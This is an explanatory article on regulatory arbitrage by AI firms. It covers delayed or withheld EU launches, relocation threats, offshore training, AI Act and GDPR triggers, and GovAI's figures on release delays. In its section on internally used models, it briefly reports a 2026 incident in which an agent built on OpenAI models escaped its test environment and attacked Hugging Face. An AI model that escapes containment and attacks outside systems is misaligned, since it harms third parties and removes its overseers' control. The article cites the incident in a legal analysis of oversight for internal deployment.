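# Regulatory arbitrage by AI firms: withheld launches, threats to relocate and computing capacity built abroad

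## What regulatory arbitrage means and what an AI firm can move

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity so that a more lenient rule, or none, applies to it, while the activity itself stays much the same. A bank does this when it books a trade through an office in a country with looser rules. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the term has spread to almost anything a firm does, or says it might do, in response to a local law. Commentators apply it to AI firms that have held products back from the European Union, warned that they or others would leave California, or built large data centres outside the United States. Holding a product back only keeps it out of a market, and a warning does not move anything. Building a data centre abroad does move activity, but cheap electricity may explain it better than any law does.

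### The term in law and finance

*White shoes in gray areas* (Murray, 2025) reports that the term became common in writing on financial regulation in the 1980s, when it described clever ways of avoiding or softening regulatory burdens. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) repeats a definition Partnoy first gave in 1997, which is financial transactions designed to cut costs, or capture profits, that exist because rules differ. In his example, an institution owns a share worth $100 and must hold extra capital against it at a cost of 1 per cent, so the position costs $101. The institution could get the same economic position for $100.50 by entering a derivative, a contract whose value tracks the share, because the capital charge on the derivative costs only half a per cent. In ordinary arbitrage, traders buy the cheaper asset and sell the more expensive one until the two prices meet. Trading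 does not close the gap in this case, which lasts until lawmakers change the rule.

Victor Fleischer, a tax scholar, applied the idea to corporate deals and tax planning in 2010. He described structuring a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) retells one of his examples, in which a company chooses to incorporate in Bermuda for tax reasons, although its business would be the same in Delaware and its owners would find it easier to govern there.

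*Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (Riles, 2014) gives the most useful account for firms that work across borders because it splits the idea into two conditions. Two things must do the same job, so that one can replace the other, and the law must treat them differently. That difference must be stable and large enough to justify the cost of switching. For example, an investor does not care whether a bank books a swap (a contract to exchange payments) in New York or Dubai, so the bank will book it in Dubai if the law there is more favorable and likely to stay so.

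Riles also separates jurisdictional arbitrage, which uses differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which uses differences between legal labels. Uber used categorical arbitrage when it treated its drivers as something other than employees, which did not require it to move. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists several ways AI firms could use categorical arbitrage under the EU's AI law, including presenting commercial work as research. Withheld launches, threats to leave and foreign data centres all depend on differences between places, so jurisdictional arbitrage is the relevant kind.

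Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what "regulatory arbitrage" covers and complains that some writers use it as a catch-all for legal avoidance in every period, which encourages the belief that all regulation is futile. The complaint applies with some force to AI, because under a loose definition every reaction to a law counts as evidence that the law has failed. Calling a move regulatory arbitrage also does not settle whether it was wrong. Luca Enriques (2019), in the Oxford Business Law Blog's *Centros@20 Series*, points out that the EU's own internal market rests partly on letting businesses choose the member state whose law suits them best.

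### From data to product

To build an AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT, a firm first needs text, images and code, which it gathers from the web, buys, or takes from its own users. It can gather this data from a server anywhere, but the data includes people's words and pictures, and the law where those people live may still apply to it.

The next stage is training, in which computers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the data well. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) puts the computation for a large general-purpose model at roughly 100 times that of earlier systems. Frontier training, meaning the computing runs that produce the most capable models of their time, occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Those chips, with the power and buildings they need,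 are called compute. Training is more tied to its location than any other stage, but only once the site exists. Before that, a firm can choose among countries, and a firm that rents its compute can choose again for the next run. The engineers do not need to be near the site, so someone in San Francisco can start a run in Texas or Norway.

Training an AI model produces a file that takes little space to store. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* observes that copying the file abroad is trivial, even though the legality of training or deploying the model may differ from one country to the next. Security concerns or export rules may still keep the file in one place.

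Firms then use the model internally, often before the public sees it, to write software and help with research on the next model. Internal use requires inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. Inference also needs chips, but a firm can spread it over many sites and serve staff on another continent. Because there is no customer at this stage, a law that applies only when a model is sold may never apply.

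A firm releases a model by offering it as an online service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. At this stage, the customers' location matters most. The firm can close its paid service to a whole country by refusing accounts and payments from there. Published weights are much harder to keep out, and a licence clause may be the only barrier. In the last stage, the firm or one of its clients builds the model into a phone, a search engine or a messaging app. They can turn such a feature on in one country and off in another without changing the model.

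Location therefore matters most where a firm trains its models and where it serves customers, and the firm can change one without changing the other. Whether the change frees it from a rule depends on what triggers the rule, such as selling in a market, handling residents' data or running a facility in the territory.

The disputes mostly concern four laws and one vetoed bill. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The EU has applied it since 2018, and UK law has a close counterpart. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the large platforms that the EU designates as "gatekeepers" to open their systems to rivals. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties according to risk and includes duties for providers of general-purpose models. According to CEPA, a policy institute that follows transatlantic affairs, American companies cite these three laws when AI products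 reach Europe late. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, in September 2024 and signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, in September 2025.

### Five responses to a local rule

A firm can comply by changing its product, data or paperwork and stay where it is. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the social network X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its model Grok after Ireland's data protection regulator took it to court. Yew and colleagues collect estimates that put the cost of complying with the AI Act as high as €400,000 for some systems, or 17 per cent of development costs. These figures cover affected AI projects in general and are a poor guide to the cost for frontier training.

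A firm can also delay or withhold a product's launch in a particular market. A delayed launch reaches one market later than another. According to Jackson, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, arrived in the EU nine months after their American debut, and then in only eight member states. In a withheld launch, the firm keeps the product out of a market and gives no release date, as Meta and Apple have done with some of their AI products. The two are often hard to tell apart at first, because a withheld launch becomes a delayed one if the firm later releases the product.

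A firm can also make an exit threat, which is a statement that it will leave a jurisdiction if a rule passes or if the authorities enforce it. A forecast that other firms will leave is a weaker claim, because the speaker promises nothing and loses nothing if the forecast is wrong. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for loosening AI rules, records a warning of the weaker sort from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. Banks made this argument long before. Riles cites the legal scholar John Coffee, by whose account the American finance industry held off tighter rules on derivatives by insisting that banks would have to move their operations abroad, though the banks stayed.

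Relocation means moving a headquarters, staff, a laboratory or a training site to another jurisdiction. People and machines can move separately, so it makes sense to treat them as two responses. There are clear precedents for moving people. Gloukhovtsev, Schouten and Mattila (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Regulatory Arbitrage*, describe the large offices that Microsoft and Amazon opened in Vancouver, a short drive from their home state of Washington, as a way around American restrictions on foreign workers. They also note that such moves can take a company away from its partners, customers and pool of labour. Pollman makes the same point about technology companies, which cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area, New York and Seattle even though these are some of the most expensive regions in the world. She argues that a firm cannot choose one law in isolation, because laws come bundled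 with talent, investors and the personal tastes of founders.

The remaining response is to move compute or training. Offshore compute is compute that a firm owns or rents outside its home country. The firm may use it for training or inference, and outsiders cannot tell which from a new building abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI telling the British government, in a consultation on copyright, that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models". A rule has displaced training if it causes a training run that would have taken place in its jurisdiction to take place in another.

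### A test in two parts

Under a workable test, each of these responses counts as arbitrage if the firm escaped a rule and carried on the activity elsewhere because of that rule.

The first part excludes moves that leave the firm subject to the rule. If a law is triggered by sales in California, a firm that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin to escape it, but keeps selling in California, is still covered. Under the second part, a rule counts as the cause only if the activity would have stayed without it. It is not enough for the rule to be one of the firm's complaints. This is hard to establish from outside, because firms rarely have a single reason for choosing a site and, when lobbying, have a strong incentive to cite the law.

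Pollman describes two older cases that qualify as regulatory arbitrage. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. The users and the service stayed the same, but the stricter privacy law would not cover them. Amazon's case is the closer parallel to AI development. It moved drone research to Canada and the United Kingdom when American aviation rules restricted drone flights and permits took a long time.

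A withheld product is harder to classify. The firm escapes the rule, at least for that product, by giving up the European market. It would have made its sales to Americans anyway, so no European sales have moved elsewhere and the second part of the definition is not met. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, also class a refusal to launch in Europe as market withdrawal and keep "arbitrage" for firms that shift operations to a more permissive country. Yew and colleagues describe this family of conduct as obeying the letter of a law while defeating its aim. Withholding a product that would break a law meant to protect people in Europe does not defeat that law's aim, because the product never reaches them. The European consumer organisation BEUC has said much the same to companies that complain of delay. CEPA reports that many European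 policymakers suspect firms of holding products back to make a political point. If they are right, a withheld launch is a form of pressure, much like a threat to leave, but it is still not arbitrage.

A firm may, however, be able to avoid the rule while keeping its European business. Yew and colleagues imagine a provider that runs its model outside the EU, has staff abroad read the output, and lets only the staff's decisions reach European users. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this arrangement.

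A data centre built abroad for cheap power fails the first part, however large it is, because the firm has escaped no rule. It passes that part if the firm would have built at home but for a legal obstacle, such as a freeze on new grid connections that would have kept it waiting for years. This holds even if the rule concerned electricity and was not written with AI safety in mind.

*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses "regulatory flight" for decisions not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. The term covers both firms that abandon a project and firms that move it to another country, but only those that move it are practising arbitrage.

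The factual question is then whether local rules have changed where firms train their most advanced models, or only where they offer the finished products.

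## Which rules a firm can escape by moving, and which only by staying out of the market

The laws that AI firms complain about are triggered by different things, so a move that ends one duty may leave another in place. The table shows how three possible moves affect the duties under each of five triggers.

| Trigger | Moving the training run | Moving the headquarters | Withholding the product |
|---|---|---|---|
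| Placing a model on the EU market (AI Act) | Duty stays | Duty stays | Duty ends, unless internal use counts |
| Handling the data of people in the EU (GDPR) | Duty stays | Duty stays in most cases | Duty ends only for data the product would have handled |
| Running a designated platform in the EU (DMA) | No effect | Duty stays | Duty ends for the new feature, stays for the platform |
| Doing business in a state | Duty stays | Duty stays while the firm sells there | Duty ends only if the firm does no other business there |
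| Running a facility on the territory | Duty ends | Duty stays | Duty stays |

### Placing a model on the EU market

Article 2 of the AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the market in the Union, wherever the provider is based. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) defines "placing on the market" as making the model available there for the first time, and free releases count as well as paid ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the usual routes as a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the model).

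The EU duties do not depend on where a model was trained. Firms that train in Texas and near Paris owe the same duties once they sell in Germany, and the French firm would not escape them by moving its next training run to Texas. Moving its headquarters out of the EU would add a duty, because a provider from outside must appoint a representative in the Union before it launches there. Withholding a model from the EU market ends the duties, except possibly for models that a firm uses internally.

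Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation must describe the training process, data, compute and energy consumption. The provider must also inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

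Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk once cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. If the argument fails, the provider must run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The security duty applies wherever the firm keeps the model, so an American data centre that holds the weights of a model on sale in Europe can come under a European rule.

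Publishing a model's weights under a free licence removes some of the paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

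### Penalties and the first requests for information

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a firm to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to any firm with turnover above €500 million, which includes every large technology company.

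The AI Office used the new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but the press had reported the requests by the 26th, so the earlier date is more likely right. One set of requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and the missing summaries of training data.

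Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the safety questions had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close contact with some. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which carried the interview, adds that firms must answer, and that the Commission can send a second request to a firm that doesn't reply before fining it. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. This spread is what we would expect if the rules apply to firms because they sell in the EU, regardless of where they train their models.

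By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that a request does not establish a breach. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers a rough guide to what may follow. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission quickly opened cases under that law against X, TikTok, Meta and others, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A firm that plans around the maximum fine is therefore probably overestimating its short-term risk. However, the AI Office now runs a whistleblower tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and staff who know how a firm trained its model can use it from anywhere.

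### Personal data, platforms, states and sites

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies in two main cases. It covers data handling connected with a firm's establishment in the EU, even if the computers are elsewhere. It also covers firms with no establishment there if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. An American company with an Irish subsidiary is therefore still covered if it uses computers in Iowa to train on Europeans' posts. Closing the Irish office would not change this, because the company would still be offering a service to Europeans. Facebook's earlier transfer of users to its American headquarters took them out of the law's reach because those users lived outside Europe.

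Withholding a product from Europe only partly frees a firm from the GDPR. A chatbot unavailable in France doesn't process conversations with people there, but its model may have learned from French people's posts, and the GDPR can still apply to that training. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €30.5 million over its database of faces from the web, although Clearview said it had no customers in the EU. To be safe, a firm that withholds its product would also have to keep Europeans' data out of its training set.

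The DMA applies to the designated platforms that gatekeepers offer to users in the EU, wherever the gatekeeper is based. Where a firm trains its models doesn't matter either, because the law regulates the operating system, app store or messaging service rather than the model. A gatekeeper that leaves a new AI feature off European phones avoids having to open that feature to rivals, but the phones' operating system remains subject to the DMA. To escape the DMA's obligations for that system, the gatekeeper would have to stop offering it in the EU, which would cost far more than withholding a feature.

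An American state can impose duties on firms that do business within its borders, and selling to residents usually counts as doing business. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. AI developers in other states who sell to Californians are in much the same position as those farmers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who proposed SB 1047, said the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were. Employing people or running an office in a state can also count as doing business there. A San Francisco laboratory that stopped selling to Californians might therefore still be covered, and would have to give up its local operations as well to be sure of escaping.

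Rules on planning permission, grid connections, water, emissions and workplace safety apply to a building because of where it stands. A firm can avoid one country's rules by building its data centre in another. Moving its headquarters or withholding a product would not have the same effect, because the building needs its permits even if nobody nearby can use the model trained there.

### Copyright and training outside the EU

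Copyright ought to be among the rules a firm can escape by moving, because the law that governs a copy is normally that of the country where someone makes it. Training involves copying, since a firm downloads and stores works before a model can learn from them. EU law allows such copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has opted out. A firm might lawfully ignore the opt-outs in a country with looser rules, train its model there and then sell it in Europe.

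*Recital 106*, in the preamble to the AI Act, is meant to close this route. Under it, any provider that places a model on the EU market should have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. If this works, a rule that depended on where the copying took place would become a condition of selling in the EU, and a firm could no longer escape it by moving its training run.

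Lawyers disagree on whether the EU's copyright directives can bind firms abroad. Quintais, in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, sets out two arguments that they can. Stieper and Denger hold that the general condition for entering the market is enough to make the directives binding on these firms. Rosati argues that the copying done in training is essential to a model that people use in the EU, so it forms part of a single process with a European connection.

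Quintais rejects both. Recitals help interpret an EU law but cannot create duties, and the binding article requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law. That law does not cover copying outside the EU, so a firm that trained abroad under foreign law has arguably complied already. Copying is also legally separate from selling the finished model. Even if a national legislature made the recital binding, ignoring it would breach the AI Act without infringing copyright. Peukert proposes a compromise in which the duty depends on whether the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks the ordinary rules already produce that result, because scraping European sites ties the copying to European territory.

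In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution that called the present law ambiguous on AI training, according to its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that Parliament wants EU law to cover the use of European content even when the training happens elsewhere, and wants to bar services that do not comply. Potomac Law's *AI Training and Copyright in Europe* notes that the resolution is not binding. The resolution also weakens the claim that recital 106 had already settled the matter, since Parliament would then have had little reason to ask for a change.

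Courts have not settled the question of training abroad either. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that in July 2026 a Munich court held the music generator Suno liable even though it was trained in the United States. The judgment can still be appealed. A case between a Hungarian publisher and Google at the EU's Court of Justice also raised questions about training. In November, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the court that those questions were hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The court could follow that advice and decide the case without ruling on training abroad.

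A firm that trains its model outside the EU may avoid some copyright claims, though it cannot count on this. If it sells the model in Europe, it must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The only open question is how much of the copying done abroad the policy must cover.

### Models that never leave the firm

A firm that withholds a model from the market avoids the AI Act's duties only if its own use of the model does not count. Whether internal use counts became a pressing question in July 2026, when an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Boursorama, *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the incident was a research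 model that the company used only internally. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) starts from this case to argue that companies cannot assume that models kept in-house are outside the Act.

The argument that the Act leaves out unreleased models rests mainly on its wording. Article 2 covers firms that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, but for *models* it mentions only placing on the market. A laboratory that keeps a model to itself does not seem to have placed it on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a release, as well as models that a firm develops and uses solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 100* quotes, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A firm that uses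 an unreleased model to write code for the next one could describe all of that work as development.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from a group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, interprets these exemptions much more narrowly. The scientific exemption applies only if research is the sole purpose of both the training and the use, and the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. A model that helps a company improve its next chatbot would probably not qualify. On Apollo's reading, the exemption for earlier testing ends as soon as staff start using the model in their work.

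Apollo also answers the argument about systems and models. Staff rarely use a model outside a system with tools and permissions. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Putting into service includes a firm's own use of the system in the Union.

Recital 97 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly makes the absence of systemic risk a condition of the exception. A frontier model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations will hardly ever meet that condition.

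Reading the Act to cover internal use fits its purpose better, since a model that can break into another company's systems is dangerous whether or not it is on sale. But this reading has a weaker legal basis, because the sentence it relies on is in a recital and is open to the same objection Quintais raises about copyright. The Commission concedes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Apollo Research calls the question open and contrasts the Act with California's SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

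Location matters more here than in the rest of the AI Act. Each of Apollo's four routes to coverage requires some link with the EU, such as a system in use there, staff who work there, or output used there. A laboratory could try to cut the link by denying its engineers in Dublin access to an unreleased model, which would be far cheaper than moving a data centre. That might not be enough, because the Commission also counts internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that runs only in California but helps operate a chatbot sold in Europe might be covered.

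### When withholding pays and when moving pays

A firm with a finished product can launch it in the regulated market now or wait. Let *C* be the compliance cost that waiting would save, *p* the chance of a penalty if the firm launches now, *F* the size of that penalty, and *L* the profit lost by waiting. The firm does better to withhold the product when

*C* + *pF* > *L*.

For a delayed launch, *L* is roughly the firm's monthly profit in that market multiplied by the months of delay. If the firm withholds a launch without setting a date, *L* can grow to all the profit it expects from the market.

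Moving a training run calls for a different sum. Let *B* be the burden of the duty, *M* the extra cost of training elsewhere, including any delay, and *q* the chance that the move ends the duty. Moving makes sense when

*qB* > *M*.

If the law is clear, *q* is either one or zero. It is zero for the AI Act's duties on models sold in Europe, so no burden would justify moving the training run. A firm that finds the burden unbearable has to stop selling its models there.

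An example with invented figures shows why a company might delay one product in the EU but launch another immediately. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. Its new voice assistant would earn €8 million a month in profit in the EU. Launching now would require €40 million of hurried legal and engineering work, which the company could avoid by waiting six months for guidance. Its lawyers also see a 10 per cent chance of a €200 million fine, which adds an expected €20 million. Launching now therefore has an expected cost of €60 million, while waiting would lose €48 million in profit, so the company waits. If its main chatbot faced the same costs but earned €50 million a month, waiting would lose €300 million, and the company would launch it immediately.

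Suppose the company could move the training of its voice assistant to another country for €30 million. The duty depends on sales in Europe, so the company would spend the €30 million and still face the €60 million. But it could avoid a freeze on new grid connections at home by building abroad. If the freeze would delay a data centre by a year, at a cost of €500 million, and building abroad would cost an extra €200 million, the company should build abroad.

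Copyright falls in between because the law is unsettled on whether training abroad avoids the need for EU licences. Suppose licences for the training data would cost €150 million under EU law, training abroad would cost an extra €100 million, and the company sees an even chance of the courts accepting the move. The expected saving on licences is €75 million, which is less than the extra cost, so the company stays. Moving would make sense only if it put the chance above two in three.

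Real firms must also consider that an order to withdraw a model could cost more than any fine, and would come after customers had started to rely on the product. A firm that hopes to get the law changed by withholding a product has another reason to wait. But *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that firms will apply EU requirements elsewhere if one set of tests and documents is cheaper than a separate set for each country. In that case, most of the expense is no longer specific to Europe, and waiting saves little of it.

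### What the triggers predict

If firms decide roughly this way, rules triggered by sales should lead them to delay or withhold products, mostly minor ones or ones that are costly to adapt, but not to change where they train models. Rules triggered by location should lead firms to move facilities but not to change where they offer their products. Most threats to move a headquarters because of a sales-based law should go unfulfilled, since the firm would also have to leave the market to escape the law.

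The prediction would be wrong if a firm moved a frontier training run out of the EU because of the AI Act, or out of California because of a law that applies to firms selling there, and kept selling in the place it left. It would also be wrong if data centres stayed under expensive local rules on power and land even though cheaper sites were available and moving would have freed them from those rules. Rules on copyright and internal use are poor tests because it is not yet legally clear whether a firm could escape them by moving.

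## How often AI releases reach the European Union late or not at all

If firms respond to sales-based rules by holding products back, the effect should appear in their release dates. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* in June 2026. It covers 375 language model releases by four American companies, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11 per cent came out in the EU later than in the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7 per cent.

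### What GovAI counted

GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases in all. This total almost certainly counts EU and UK cases separately, because 11 per cent of 375 is about 41 and 7 per cent is about 26, which together come close to 68. A model that was late in both markets would therefore appear twice. The number of different models would be between about 41, if every model that was late in the UK was also late in the EU, and 68, if none was.

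For each case, the researchers searched public sources for the most likely reason. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, without claiming it was the only cause. Nine cases appeared to have another main cause, such as a shortage of compute, missing support for local languages or a product that was not ready. GovAI's summary gives no main cause for the other three.

Public information about why a launch was delayed comes largely from the company itself. A company that is short of chips has some reason to blame a regulator, which would inflate the figure of 56, and a company that fears a lawsuit has some reason to say nothing, which would shrink it. Outsiders cannot measure either effect. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said European regulation, mainly the GDPR, had led companies to delay or withhold models, in a statement quoted in Markeviciute's *Data protection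 rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. He left out the word "tentatively", which the study uses. The study's more cautious wording is the better guide, especially as the study has not been formally peer reviewed.

The percentages also give every release the same weight, so a small variant that few people used counts as much as a flagship. And they pool four companies that behaved differently. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU, so the combined rate for the other three must have been below 11 per cent.

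GovAI's study counts models, but many of the best-known European delays involve features built on models. A phone feature or a new kind of search result can be missing from the EU even though the model behind it has been on sale there for months, and GovAI's figures would not include that delay.

### The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus

Delays to the most capable model of the time show more directly whether Europe is losing access to the best AI. GovAI identified that model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model, and the EU waited once, for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. People in the EU could not use it in Anthropic's web app for 71 days, while it ranked first.

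Developers in the EU could use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's API from the day it was released. A programmer in Lisbon could therefore sell local customers a product built on the model weeks before they could use Anthropic's own chatbot.

Data protection law plausibly explains the split, although GovAI's summary does not give an explanation. A business that builds on an API usually decides what personal data to collect and why, so the GDPR places most of the duties towards users on that business. The model's supplier mainly has to follow the business's instructions. When Anthropic runs the chatbot itself, it owes those duties directly to every user. The AI Act explains the split much less well, because it did not enter into force until August 2024 and it counts both apps and APIs as ways of placing a model on the market.

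### Data protection as the main barrier

GovAI identifies data protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially where firms train on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced higher barriers than text-only models. This makes sense because a recording of someone's voice or face is usually personal data, and a phone camera pointed at a street records people who haven't agreed to it. ChatGPT's video and screen sharing, which let users show the chatbot their surroundings, launched in the United States in December 2024. It didn't reach the EU, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein until 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unlocks video and screen sharing for ChatGPT in Europe*.

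The difference between the EU and the UK is harder to explain by the text of the law, since their rules on personal data are almost the same. GovAI attributes the gap of about 15 releases to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to slower guidance there on how the rules apply to language models. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with regulators. For example, missing language support is one of the non-regulatory causes GovAI lists, and most EU countries need a language other than English. But there are only nine non-regulatory cases across both markets, so they cannot account for the whole difference.

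The British regulator's record fits GovAI's explanation reasonably well. The Information Commissioner's Office spent two years supervising leading developers and published its findings in October 2026. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data, and many explained their use of it poorly. Several large developers then improved their practices or promised to. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies because their European bases are in Dublin, has intervened before a launch more than once. The same legal text may well be less of an obstacle to a firm if the regulator objects after the product is on sale.

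### Whether the AI Act has delayed any model

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection law, had caused a delay. The Act had little opportunity to cause one, because its duties for general-purpose models overlapped with only the last ten months of the eight-year dataset and enforcement began after the dataset ended. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could still create barriers.

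Those ten months are still informative. GovAI found that delays became less common over time, and that in the first five months of 2026 all four companies brought every publicly released model to the EU and the UK without delay. If the Act's paperwork were a serious obstacle to releasing a model, some companies would probably have started holding models back once the duties applied, even without the threat of a fine.

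GovAI suggests that the companies had grown from research groups into commercial firms with proper compliance departments, and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to chatbots. Commercial growth also increases the profit lost by waiting, which is *L* in the earlier inequality. This loss was close to zero for a research model in 2020 and is very large for a flagship chatbot in 2026, while the cost of compliance has probably not grown nearly as fast.

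OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 to paying users worldwide on 7 October 2026, two months after the Commission gained its powers to fine, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Some providers seem to have kept models available without finishing the paperwork. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that when enforcement started in August, about 20 models still lacked the public summary of training data that the Act requires. Some of the published summaries were vague. Anthropic, for instance, wrote only that "some data was collected" up to a given date. A firm that leaves out a document or words it loosely is taking a legal risk to stay in the market rather than withholding its product.

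Other changes in EU law could affect how often AI releases are delayed or withheld. Markeviciute notes that the European Parliament is considering the Digital Omnibus, a package meant partly to make data rules more workable for AI development, and that the EU is reviewing its copyright rules for AI. The omnibus might remove some of the obstacles that GovAI found, and stricter copyright rules could add new ones.

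### Google's chatbot and its search summaries

Google opened Bard, its first chatbot, to users in the United States and the UK in March 2023, but not to users in the EU until July. CEPA reports that Google postponed the European release after the Irish regulator expressed concerns. Bard is one of the clearer cases because Google is not the only source for the explanation. British users had Bard from the start under nearly the same law, which illustrates the difference between regulators that GovAI describes. Gemini, which replaced Bard, also faced delays in Europe.

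The reason for the nine-month wait for AI Overviews is less clear. Google launched these search summaries in the United States in May 2024 and expanded them to more than 100 countries before the EU, so the usual practice of launching at home first cannot explain the delay. When CEPA researchers ran the same search in Washington and Brussels, they got an AI-written summary in Washington but only a list of links in Brussels.

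It is unclear which European rule kept AI Overviews out of Brussels. It may have been the GDPR or the DMA. The EU has designated Google's search engine as a gatekeeper platform under the DMA, which restricts how a gatekeeper presents its own services there. Google's public complaints do not settle the question. Jackson reports that Matt Brittin, then Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, objected to more than 100 pieces of digital legislation since 2019 and said their complexity was a bigger problem than their number, but this was a complaint about EU law as a whole.

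CEPA also mentions YouTube features built on Gemini that were available only in the United States. Canadians and Australians could not use them either, so their absence from Europe is not evidence that European law kept them out.

### OpenAI's delays, from Sora to Dots

In December 2024, OpenAI released Sora, which makes short videos from written descriptions, in much of the world but not in the EU or the UK. Burke (2025), in *Innovation Gap*, found that it was still unavailable there in late January, and that guides to reaching it through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, were already spreading among Europeans. OpenAI released it in both markets at the end of February.

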